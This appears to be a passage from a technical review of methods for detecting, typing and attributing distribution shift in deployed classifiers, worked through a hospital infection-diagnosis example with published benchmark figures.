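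A calibration step uses labelled data to choose a pair of cut-offs, one for the true error and one for the predicted error. It tries many pairs and calculates the power and the false-discovery proportion of each. Power is the share of high-error cases that the estimator flags, and the false-discovery proportion is the share of flagged cases whose error is low. The step then chooses the pair with the highest power among those with a false-discovery proportion below 0.2.

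In the running example, suppose the estimator flags 75 of 1,000 calibration patients, and the classifier is wrong about 60 of them. The classifier makes 100 errors in all, so the estimator's power is 0.60 and its false-discovery proportion is 0.20. After a covariate shift, the estimator flags 135 of 1,000 patients. Subtracting the 15 false discoveries found in calibration gives a lower bound of 120 errors, before allowing for sampling error. Amoukou and colleagues can compare this bound with all 100 calibration errors or, for a more sensitive test, with the 60 that the estimator flagged.

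The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of all patients who are flagged but correctly classified is no higher than it was in calibration. This assumption can fail even if the estimator works as well as before. If the estimator flags twice as many patients and a fifth of those flags are still wrong, false discoveries rise from 15 to 30. In the experiments, the assumption held about half the time, and when it failed, the excess was often below 0.01.

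Concept shift is a more serious problem because the estimator, like the two-sample tests, uses only the inputs. In the concept-shift version of the running example, it still flags 75 patients in 1,000 although the errors double. Conversely, if more older patients arrive just as a change in the disease makes them easier to classify, the estimator flags more patients although the error rate hasn't risen. Without labels, the staff cannot discover either mistake.

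### How well the error estimator worked

Amoukou and colleagues generated more than 7,000 shifts in four tabular datasets by removing certain kinds of cases from the training data and gradually bringing them back after deployment. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the errors, but the calibrated monitor still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler version, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

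These figures are only partly comparable because the set of harmful shifts differed between monitors. A shift counted as harmful for a monitor if that monitor's own test raised an alarm when given the true errors, which was the case for 2,971 shifts with the calibrated monitor and 1,218 with the simpler one. The design also favours input-based methods, because each shift brings back a recognisable group of cases.

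Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues used US census data to train a model for each state that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The calibrated monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the shifts. A hospital without labels could therefore take an alarm seriously, but should not treat the absence of one as evidence that the classifier still works.

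### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models is another proxy for harm. Detectron, the method in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains critics that match the deployed model on its training data but disagree with it as often as possible on new data. Critics have more room to disagree on inputs that the training data barely cover, because models that fit the training data equally well can make different predictions there. The deployed model's predictions on such inputs are therefore poorly supported. Detectron raises an alarm when critics disagree with the deployed model more often than they would on unshifted data.

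However, a model can still be right about poorly supported cases. In an appendix to *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou and colleagues construct a harmless shift in which the deployed model remains correct on the new cases, but a flexible critic learns to contradict it and causes a false alarm. How often this happens depends on the type of critic and the amount of data. Detectron also addresses only covariate shift, so, like the error estimator, it misses a change in P(Y|X) alone.

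Training a critic to disagree is difficult because the usual training losses only approximate the amount of disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a better loss and reports that, on heart-disease data with five levels of severity, it improved Detectron's shift detection at every sample size tested. With only two classes, the new loss is equivalent to the old one, so it would not help the hospital's classifier.

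*Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports that disagreement monitoring performed poorly with ensembles of incremental decision trees on nearly all the streams tested, but not with neural networks. It suggests that these trees change too little in response to new data for a critic to show what they could have learned. Ensembles of these trees are among the strongest methods for tabular streams, so disagreement is not yet a usable substitute for labels in many streaming systems.

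## Telling covariate, label and concept shift apart

Rising losses show that a classifier is making more mistakes, but not whether the change is in the patient population (covariate shift), the prevalence of the disease (label shift) or the relationship between symptoms and disease (concept shift). Without labels, some of these explanations fit the data equally well, no matter how much data is collected.

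### What unlabelled data leave open

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have an infection, and a classifier flags every patient with a fever. Fever occurs in 90% of infected patients and 20% of the others, so the classifier's sensitivity (the share of infected patients it flags) is 0.9 and its specificity (the share of uninfected patients it doesn't flag) is 0.8. It flags 0.10×0.9 + 0.90×0.2 = 27% of patients. One month, it flags 41%.

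If this is label shift, the infection has spread, and its prevalence is 30% by the calculation below. If a nearby clinic has closed and its feverish patients now come to the hospital, this is covariate shift. A third of feverish patients and 1.4% of the rest are still infected, so the prevalence is 0.41×0.333 + 0.59×0.014, or about 14%. If a new virus is causing fevers, this is concept shift, and the prevalence may still be 10%. The unlabelled data are the same in all three cases, and collecting more would only give a more precise estimate of the share of patients with fever, which is 41% here.

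We can never rule out covariate shift from inputs alone, because any new P(X) is compatible with an unchanged P(Y|X). Knowing the causes can make one explanation more plausible. Lipton and colleagues argue that the label shift assumption suits diagnosis, where diseases cause the symptoms that the model observes. They also warn that neither the covariate shift nor the label shift assumption holds if an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the labels.

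### Estimating the new class frequencies

Under label shift, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If π is the new prevalence, the share of flagged patients must satisfy

0.41 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

π = (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.30

For more than two classes, let C be the matrix of joint probabilities P(ŷ,y) in the reference sample, q the new distribution of predictions, and w(y) = P_new(y)/P_old(y). Then q = Cw, so

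w = C⁻¹q

In the example, w is 3 for infected patients and 0.78 for the others.

Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies sampling error. With 100 new patients, the flagged share has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so the prevalence estimate has a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% interval from about 16% to 44%. With 1,000 patients, the estimate's standard error falls to 2.2 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the divisor would be only 0.2, and the standard error with 100 patients would be 25 points. The estimate would be negative if the original classifier flagged fewer than 20% of patients. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero.

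The matrix has no inverse if the classifier never predicts some rare class. Two remedies are to use the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its predicted labels, or to merge classes. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a variant that shrinks the weights towards 1, which makes them more stable when data are scarce.

It also describes a maximum-likelihood method that needs no matrix. The method starts from the old prevalence, computes each new patient's probability of infection by Bayes' rule, uses the average as the next prevalence estimate, and repeats. In the fever example, the first round gives 14%, which is the covariate-shift answer. The second gives 19%, and later rounds approach 30%. Because the method treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones, badly calibrated probabilities bias the result.

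### Testing whether label shift fits

These estimates rely on the assumption that P(X|Y) has not changed. Lipton and colleagues propose a way to check this without new labels. The user weights each labelled reference case by w(y) and compares the weighted sample with the new inputs, using a kernel distance such as the maximum mean discrepancy. Under label shift, the two should match apart from sampling error.

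The check needs information that the estimate did not use. In the example, fever alone would always fit, because π was chosen to reproduce the 41%. Suppose 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a cough. At a prevalence of 30%, 31% of all patients should have a cough. If only 20% do, label shift is the wrong explanation. A match would not prove label shift, because a covariate shift can produce the same inputs.

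With labels from both periods, staff can directly test the assumption that P(X|Y) is unchanged. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, pool the old and new cases and shuffle the "old" and "new" marks separately among infected and uninfected patients. If the assumption holds, the real marks should separate the inputs no better than the shuffled ones. A single test of this kind keeps its false-alarm probability at the stated level when the labels are discrete. Their test of P(Y|X) is approximate because it simulates labels from an estimated model, whose errors can raise the false-alarm probability.

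They measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which divides the total shift in two ways:

D(X,Y) = D(X) + D(Y|X) = D(Y) + D(X|Y)

The label shift in the fever example totals 0.154. The second division assigns all of it to P(Y), while the first assigns 0.046 to P(X) and 0.108 to P(Y|X). A method that considers only covariate and concept shift would therefore attribute 70% of this pure label shift to a change in the relation between symptoms and disease.

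Maia Polo and colleagues created label shifts in two image datasets and a set of product reviews. Except when the shifts were very small, their tests correctly found changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) but not in P(X|Y). In their data on Brazilian borrowers, P(X) and P(X|Y) moved steadily away from their August 2019 state, and from February 2020 changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up a growing share of the total. The researchers suggest that banks' pandemic relief measures were responsible, but the tests cannot confirm a cause. The method compares batches, so a hospital that repeats it every month has to correct for the number of tests.

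### How WATCH separates mild shifts from harmful ones

WATCH, the monitor by Prinster and colleagues, runs two conformal test martingales side by side. The main one uses a score that depends on the label, such as the size of the model's error. The other uses only the inputs, scoring each case by its distance from its nearest neighbours.

The main martingale starts as an ordinary one. When the input martingale passes a set threshold, WATCH begins to adapt. It trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the classifier's odds estimate the density ratio

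w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

WATCH then stops adding cases to the reference sample and ranks each new score with weights proportional to this ratio:

p_t = Σ w_i [1(s_i > s_t) + v_t · 1(s_i = s_t)]

The weights add up to 1, the sum includes the new case, and v_t is the random tie-breaker. In the ordinary version, all weights are equal.

In the covariate-shift version of the running example, suppose the reference sample contains 300 younger patients, with 15 errors among them, and 100 older patients, with 25. When the share of older patients rises from 0.25 to 0.75, each older patient gets a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 1/3. Errors then make up (15/3 + 25×3)/400 = 20% of the weighted sample, which matches their new frequency in the stream. Apart from estimation error, the p-values are uniform again, so the gambler can't expect to gain by betting against uniformity.

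But the classifier's error rate has doubled. WATCH would treat this shift as mild because it checks whether a model's prediction sets contain the true label at a target rate, such as 90%, and larger sets for older patients can maintain that rate. A hospital that acts on single predictions would consider the shift harmful and would also need to monitor the loss.

If a new patient resembles nobody in the reference sample, the patient's own weight dominates the sum. The p-value is then almost random and gives no evidence of a problem. When that weight is so large that the prediction set must include every label, WATCH sets v_t to zero, which makes the p-value smaller and an alarm more likely. This breaks the uniformity of the p-values, which the false-alarm guarantee depends on.

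The two martingales together give a diagnosis:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for adaptation |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift |

For example, a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would change the risk of sepsis at a given age without changing the ages of the patients, so only the main martingale should react.

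The middle row is the least certain. An alarm from the main martingale means that P(Y|X) has changed or that the estimated density ratio is wrong, and the input martingale cannot rule out a concept shift that came with a covariate shift. A label shift can also set off both martingales, since it usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). Alarms also depend on the density-ratio estimator. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, WATCH raised an alarm when the estimator was logistic regression, which could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, but adapted to the same shift without an alarm when the estimator was a neural network.

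### WATCH on real data with simulated shifts

Prinster and colleagues created shifts in three tabular datasets, on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. In the medical data, they made later patients younger and better educated. The standard martingale raised alarms, although its prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before. WATCH raised no alarms, and its intervals narrowed while still meeting the 90% target.

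The detection speed experiments used concept shifts created by changing the labels of certain cases. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in observations, over 200 runs. "Loss" refers to the tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas, applied to how often the prediction sets miss the true value.

| Dataset | WATCH, false-alarm probability 0.01 | Standard martingale, same level | Loss, same level | WATCH, average run length 20,000 | Loss, same run length |
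|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected shifts no faster than the standard martingale, so the benefit of its weights is fewer unnecessary alarms. Its large advantage over the loss test almost disappears on two of the three datasets when both methods control the average run length instead. The shifts also came only 100 observations after deployment, so the results are weak evidence about late shifts, which are the hardest for martingales to detect.

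On small photographs with the mildest level of corruption, WATCH raised an average of 12.2 unnecessary alarms, compared with 34.3 for the standard martingale. At the most severe level, its delay was 130 observations, compared with 170 for the standard martingale. The researchers chose where to draw the line between mild and harmful corruption. They present the lack of an alarm in one example with medium corruption as successful adaptation, but they class medium corruption as harmful in their overall figures.

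To test the diagnosis, they simulated a mild covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift in the medical data. Averaged over 200 runs, the two martingales followed the expected pattern in each case. But a hospital has only one run, and the averages don't show how often a single run would have given the right diagnosis.

### A missing assumption

In their original paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct. While using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory, they later found that this was false. The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which the next observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order.

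Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third repeats the second, and if they agree, the third is another coin flip. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second p-value is below one half, the third p-value averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A gambler who notices this expects to gain 8.3% on the third bet, so the limit on false alarms fails even though the weights are exactly right.

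The correction doesn't affect the experiments, because their data were independent. But clustered errors violate the condition, because the next patient's outcome depends on the latest patient's.

The fixed reference sample also makes the p-values depend on one another after adaptation begins, as it does in other monitors with a fixed reference. The theorem then applies directly only to the first of these p-values. Prinster and colleagues say that the guarantee requires either a fresh reference sample for every observation or one large enough to match the true distribution of scores, but a hospital with a few hundred reference patients has neither.

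### Two discriminators

The monitor in *What Changed?* by Oda compares old and recent data directly, without using the deployed model. Its statistical basis comes from a companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026). The method mixes equal numbers of old and recent cases and uses Z to record which group each case belongs to. One classifier, or discriminator, predicts Z from the input X, and another predicts Z from X and the label Y. If Y helps predict Z when X is already known, the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

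Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It divides exactly:

I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first term on the right, I_x, measures change in the inputs. The other, D, is zero under any covariate shift. To estimate them, the monitor computes each discriminator's cross-entropy (CE), the average of −log of the probability it gave to the right answer on held-out cases:

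I_x = ln 2 − CE(Z|X)

D = CE(Z|X) − CE(Z|X,Y)

A discriminator that can only guess has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. The table applies the formulas to the three versions of the running example. The input is the patient's age group in the covariate row and the classifier's flag in the label row.

| Version | Input term I_x | Label term D |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.131 | 0 |
| Label shift | 0.040 | 0.046 |
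| Concept shift | 0 | 0.046 |

The monitor reports "real" drift when D is clearly above zero and "virtual" drift when only I_x is. It has no category for label shift and would report it as real drift, with the same D as the concept shift. Staff could tell the two apart with the test that shuffles old and new marks within each label.

Models do badly on inputs unlike their training data, so the seemingly simpler method of training one model on each dataset and testing it on the other can indicate concept shift where there is none. In a simulation by Oda, a score from this method rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs moved apart, although P(Y|X) never changed. His estimate of D stayed within 0.002 of zero.

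Poor discriminators can still make the measured value inaccurate. If the input-only discriminator performs worse than it should by ε₁ and the other by ε₂, the measured value is D + ε₁ − ε₂. An input-only discriminator that is too simple can therefore cause a false alarm. Oda constructed a case where only the spread of the inputs changed and logistic regression could not represent the difference. The measured value was 0.024 when the true value was zero, and more flexible discriminators removed the error.

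### When old and new inputs barely overlap

If every old patient was under 60 and every recent one is over 80, age alone identifies the period. The label can add nothing, so D is zero whether or not the disease behaves differently in the new patients. More generally, the total information about Z cannot exceed ln 2, so

D ≤ ln 2 − I_x

Oda therefore adds a third verdict, "incomparable", for when I_x exceeds 90% of ln 2. D can then be at most 0.069, so a low value is not evidence that P(Y|X) is unchanged. The monitor requests more data or a new reference sample instead of reporting a covariate shift. This is more cautious than WATCH, which would attribute such an alarm to extreme covariate shift even though it would be impossible to tell whether P(Y|X) had also changed.

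The 90% limit is a design choice. Limits of 80% and 95% gave the same verdicts in the benchmark, but only because its covariate shifts were never close to those limits. The benchmark therefore did not test the third verdict.

### Typing accuracy and the comparison with WATCH

Oda tested the monitor on the same synthetic streams as the error-rate detectors, which cannot identify the type of shift. He also re-implemented WATCH and ran it on some of these streams. SEA is the stream with a modest concept shift, and STAGGER is the one in which the rule changes completely.

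| Result | Two-axis monitor | Re-implemented WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged streams with a false alarm | 0 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| SEA shifts missed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct type among detected shifts | 100% | 100% |
| Delay in observations | 500 to 1,650 | STAGGER 34 to 51, covariate 55 to 103, SEA 821 and 5,506 |

WATCH correctly identified the type of every shift it detected, and it detected sharp shifts far faster than the two-axis monitor. At 100 patients a day, WATCH would have detected the STAGGER shift within a day, while the two-axis monitor needs 5 to 17 days because it processes data in blocks. The two-axis monitor did better on the subtle shift and raised fewer false alarms.

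The false-alarm comparison is weaker evidence against WATCH than it appears. Oda raised an alarm when a CUSUM of the martingale crossed a threshold, and the thresholds went up to 10,000. On the usual scale, a threshold of 10,000 guarantees only that the average run length, the mean time to a false alarm, is at least 10,000 observations. His streams had 20,000 observations, so a few false alarms would be consistent with the guarantee. He also estimated the density ratio by logistic regression and reports that the weights became unstable, so a different estimator might have worked better.

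The test was also small. With no false alarms on ten unchanged streams, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%. Oda is the only author of both papers, and he designed the monitor, chose the streams and built the version of WATCH used for comparison. He states that the results concern that version under his protocol. An independent test with more streams could change the ranking.

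Shifts in real data are also less clear-cut than the synthetic ones. On INSECTS, a benchmark stream with five documented changes linked to temperature, Oda found that every change affected both terms, with I_x between 0.26 and 0.31 and D between 0.13 and 0.24. The monitor reports all such mixtures as real drift, so the separate values of I_x and D are more informative than the verdict.

The monitor can't compute the label term until labels arrive, so late labels delay the detection of concept shift. In Oda's test, the monitor detected concept shifts after 1,300 observations when labels were immediate, after 2,300 when they came 1,000 observations late, and after 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. Covariate shifts took no longer to detect, and there were still no false alarms.

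Late labels could do more harm when a shift changes both the inputs and P(Y|X). The monitor would first detect only the change in the inputs and report a covariate shift. It would then replace its reference sample with recent data, as it does after every alarm. When the labels arrived, the reference and current samples would both come from after the shift, and the change in P(Y|X) could go unnoticed. To avoid this, staff could keep the old reference sample until the labels for the new cases arrive.

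## Attributing a performance drop to variables and causal mechanisms

Knowing the type of a shift narrows the search for its cause, but hospital staff will also want to know which variables changed and how many extra errors each change caused. Attribution methods divide a drop in performance among the changes that caused it. They usually run after an alarm and compare a reference window of normal data with a current window. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of comparing last week with this week. Most methods need true labels from both windows, so late labels delay attribution too.

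The measured drop depends on the choice of current window. Including patients from before the shift makes the drop look smaller. The window that triggered the alarm may overstate the drop, because its errors may have been high partly by chance. Patients who arrive after the alarm give a fairer estimate.

In this section's worked example, which uses invented figures, the hospital classifier's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. It falls because the proportion of older patients rises and, at the same time, a new strain makes the infection harder to recognise, mainly in older patients.

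| Patients | Share before | Share after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Older | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

### Comparing errors on shared inputs

To measure a change in P(Y|X), staff have to compare the model's errors on similar patients before and after the shift, which is possible only for patients who occur in both windows. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore construct a shared distribution S over the inputs. If p and q are the densities of the inputs in the reference and current windows, the density of S is proportional to

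p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large only where both p and q are large. Let R_P(x) be the expected loss for input x before the shift and R_Q(x) the expected loss after it. The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of more hard cases of a kind the model already knew
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of a changed relation between inputs and labels
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of cases that were rare or absent before

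In the worked example, older patients make up 34% of S. The three terms are 0.017, 0.077 and 0.046. The changed age mix accounts for the first and third, which add up to 0.063 of the extra error, and the new strain accounts for the other 0.077.

Because p and q are unknown for real records, Cai and colleagues estimate the weights as WATCH does, with a classifier that separates current inputs from reference ones. When the windows are the same size, each reference case is weighted by its estimated probability of being current, and each current case by its estimated probability of being a reference case. The weighted average losses over the reference and current cases then estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q], respectively.

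A test of the method used US census data and a model that predicts whether a person has a job, with education deliberately left out of the inputs. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to a change in P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and only 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two terms for changes in the inputs. After education was added and the model was retrained on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

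In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed 17.2 points to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to the other terms. When young people were merely over-represented, the two input terms were 2.0 and 5.2 points. Reweighting the existing data then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the larger term is supposed to mean that new data is needed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary, and the sum of the two terms is probably more useful.

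The result also depends on which inputs staff condition on. For a satellite-image classifier, Cai and colleagues conditioned on the model's learned features instead of the raw images. With ordinary training, nearly all of the 7.4-point drop came from changes in the features' distribution. A method designed to make old and new features look alike reduced that part to 1.7 points, but the part due to a changed relation between features and labels rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the total drop was nearly the same.

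### Swapping mechanisms one at a time

Two or three terms are too coarse if the staff need to know whether laboratory values, vital signs or age caused the trouble. A causal graph, which shows which variables directly influence which others, permits a finer division. It factors the joint distribution into mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

P(V₁, …, V_n) = Π P(V_i | causes of V_i)

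If only one mechanism changes, every variable downstream of it may shift. Testing each variable separately would flag them all, but the factorisation can isolate the source.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to explain why a distribution had changed, measuring each mechanism's contribution by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why did the Model Fail?* that this measure ignores the model, so a large change in a variable the model hardly uses gets a high score even though it barely affects performance. They instead calculate how the model's expected loss would change if some mechanisms took their current form and the rest kept their old one.

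No patients come from such a mixed distribution, so the method reweights the reference patients. The weight for one changed mechanism is the ratio of its current probability to its old one. Two classifiers of the same kind can estimate this ratio. One uses the variable and its causes, and the other uses only the causes. The weight is the first classifier's odds divided by the second's. If several mechanisms changed, the method multiplies their weights.

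The worked example has two mechanisms, P(X) and P(Y|X), and therefore four combinations:

| Mechanisms in their current form | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 |
| P(X) only | 0.86 |
| P(Y\|X) only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.76 |

If P(X) changes first, it lowers performance by 0.04, and P(Y|X) then lowers it by another 0.10. In the opposite order, P(Y|X) lowers it by 0.06 and P(X) by 0.08. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, averages a mechanism's contribution to the drop over all orders. P(X) gets (0.04 + 0.08)/2 = 0.06 and P(Y|X) gets (0.10 + 0.06)/2 = 0.08, which add up to the full drop of 0.14. A mechanism that hasn't changed, or whose change never affects the loss, gets zero, and one whose change improved performance gets a negative value.

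These values are close to the 0.063 and 0.077 from the shared distribution. With two mechanisms, the Shapley method is equivalent to comparing old and new errors on an equal mixture of reference and current inputs. In that mixture, 35% of patients are older, compared with 34% in S.

### What the Shapley value does with interactions

Separately, the two changes would lower performance by 0.04 and 0.06, or 0.10 in total. The remaining 0.04 arises only because there are more older patients just when older patients have become harder to diagnose. Neither change causes it alone, and the Shapley value assigns half of it to each by convention.

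So a Shapley value does not predict how much accuracy a repair would restore. If the hospital could undo the concept shift while the new age mix remained, accuracy would return to 0.86, a gain of 0.10, although the Shapley value for the concept shift is 0.08. Undoing only the change in the age mix would gain 0.08, although its Shapley value is 0.06. To choose between repairs, staff should compare the four accuracies directly.

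Each additional mechanism doubles the number of combinations. Six mechanisms have 64 and twenty have about a million, so Zhang and colleagues sample the combinations when there are many.

They applied the method to a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on patients from the Midwestern United States and used in the South. The graph had six nodes, some of which grouped several variables, such as the vital signs. To create a shift with a known cause, they removed many older patients from the training data. Age accounted for 0.0108 of the 0.0366 rise in the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), or 29.5%. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the rise by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on only the 250 available Southern records or on both datasets combined.

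Zhang and colleagues tested the method on artificial portraits by altering between one and six mechanisms. On average, 72% to 100% of the largest attributions belonged to the altered mechanisms. The test used 10,000 images and the correct causal graph, but a hospital may not have that much data or know the correct graph.

### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

The same drop can have different attributions under different causal graphs. In the label-shift version of the running example, the error rate rises by 0.10. If the graph has the disease causing the symptoms, the mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X|Y), and P(Y) correctly gets the whole 0.10. If the staff reverse the arrow and use the classifier's flag as X, P(Y|X) gets 0.116 and P(X) gets −0.016. The hospital might then retrain the model when updating its class frequencies would have been enough.

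Both sets of numbers add up to 0.10, so the total can't be used to check the graph. Zhang and colleagues note that observational data generally cannot determine the direction of the arrows either. The graph therefore has to come from people who know how the data arise. When they used a wrong graph in a simulation of pure concept shift, the method attributed part of the drop to each mechanism. When they treated each variable's marginal distribution as a separate mechanism, the attributions were no longer meaningful.

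Causes missing from the data create a similar problem. In the test with the employment model, a difference in education between the two states looked like a change in P(Y|X). None of the performance drop can be attributed to a variable that nobody recorded, so its effect appears in the mechanisms of the variables it influences. Zhang and colleagues assume that the data contain every variable in the system. A large attribution to P(Y|X) is therefore as much a reason to look for an omitted variable as it is evidence that the disease has changed.

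### Poor overlap and small samples

Reweighting works only if the reference window contains patients like the current ones. If older patients made up 1% of the reference window and half of the current one, reweighting for the change in P(X) would count each older reference patient 50 times, so a handful of people would determine the result. Multiplying the weights for several mechanisms makes the problem worse.

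Cai and colleagues' weights are more stable because they lie between 0 and 1 before normalisation. But the concept term describes only the kinds of patients common to both windows. If the disease has changed in a kind of patient the hospital had never seen before, the extra errors count towards the term for unfamiliar inputs. If the windows have no kinds of patients in common, the decomposition is invalid.

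Small samples are the more common problem after an alarm. With 100 labelled patients from one day, the drop of 0.14 in the worked example has a standard error of about 0.04. The staff could be confident that accuracy had fallen, but not that the change in P(Y|X), which accounts for 0.08 of the drop, did more harm than the change in P(X), which accounts for 0.06.

Estimating the weights adds further error. Zhang and colleagues measured this in a simulation with one input and one output, in which the correct attribution to P(Y|X) was 0.169. When they estimated the weights with boosted decision trees, as in their main experiments, the root-mean-square error was 0.18 with 1,000 samples, larger than the attribution. It was still 0.12 with 10,000 samples and fell to about 0.04 with 50,000, which the hospital would need 500 days to collect. Logistic regression had a lower error of 0.10 with 1,000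 samples, but it was too simple to represent the weights and hardly improved with more data. Given these errors, the attributions from 250 Southern patients look unreliable, although the method did detect the age shift that the researchers had created.

### Finding the patients who lose most

An average can hide a serious failure in one group. In the worked example, the error rate rises by one percentage point among younger patients and by 21 among older ones. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) propose SHIFT, a pair of tests that look for such groups without a causal graph.

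The user first chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding, as a share ε of the data, and the largest acceptable rise in loss, τ. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup of that size has suffered a rise above τ. For a change in P(Y|X), the hypothesis to reject is that

E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X) | X in A] ≤ τ for every subgroup A

There is a separate test for covariate shift. The procedure looks for the worst-affected subgroup in one part of the data and tests that subgroup on the rest. Without this split, chance alone would always make some subgroup appear affected.

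If a test rejects its hypothesis, SHIFT checks, for each variable or small set of variables, whether a shift in it alone would account for the losses in every subgroup. It keeps the explanations that the data don't contradict. With enough data, it keeps the true explanation at least 95% of the time at the usual significance level, provided that explanation is among the candidates. But it can also keep any number of wrong explanations, and it rules out fewer of them when the sample is small, so the variables it keeps are only possible explanations.

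Singh and colleagues simulated shifts confined to one subgroup, with 8,000 labeled cases from each period. SHIFT detected 56% of the concept shifts, compared with 26% and 6% for two general kernel tests. It detected 94% of the covariate shifts, compared with 0% and 46% for the same two tests.

Its most convincing result concerns a model that predicts unplanned readmission. The model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points in one subgroup, which made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency-department encounters was the leading explanation for both covariate and concept shift, which suggested that the variable measured different things at the two hospitals. The researchers then found that the hospitals extracted it differently. After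 they corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant.

The benefit of targeted retraining is less certain. A model of public health insurance coverage, trained in Nebraska, scored 69.2 in Louisiana on a ranking measure called AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Retraining it on all the data raised the score to 73.0. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables that SHIFT had identified, raised the score to 74.8, but the confidence intervals for these two scores overlap.

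### Finding the features behind a concept shift

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, start from the idea that most of an old model may still be right. Their method, SGShift, keeps the model fixed and learns the smallest correction that makes it fit the new labels. For a yes-or-no label, the correction applies to the log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_K x_K

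A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the explanation. If the coefficient for older patients is 1, for example, an older patient whose estimated risk was 0.10 now has a risk of 0.23.

The old model's mistakes can look like a shift in P(Y|X). If it never learned to assess older patients, it will need a correction once many of them arrive, even if P(Y|X) is unchanged. One version of the method, SGShift-A, fits a further correction to both periods, so that errors present all along don't count as a shift. This helps only with mistakes that appear in the reference data.

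Another version, SGShift-K, adds a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations as the real features but no relation to the label beyond what the real features provide. The method counts a real feature as a discovery only if it does clearly better than its copy. This limits the expected share of false discoveries, provided the user can model the feature distribution well enough to make valid copies.

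Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets with artificial changes to the labels. They measured how well it ranked changed features above unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SGShift-K scored between 0.86 and 0.99 when a few features had changed, while the best competing method in each test scored 0.76 to 0.83. When more than 60% of the features had changed, SGShift-K still scored 0.82 to 0.95. On one dataset, at a 5% false-positive rate, it found more than half of the changed features from 100 new cases and more than 85% from 500. A hospital could collect that many labels within a week.

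On real shifts, attributions cannot be checked directly because the features that changed are unknown. In 87 comparisons between US states, a sparse correction to an income model always recovered 90% of the lost performance with fewer than half of the features, and often with fewer than 5%. Small corrections are therefore often enough, but they may use a feature that did not change because it is correlated with one that did. For COVID-19 hospitalisations, the leading feature was respiratory failure, which became less predictive after the Omicron variant arrived. This agrees with clinical reports of milder lung disease, though the researchers looked for the agreement after seeing the result.

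### Explaining a change in predictions

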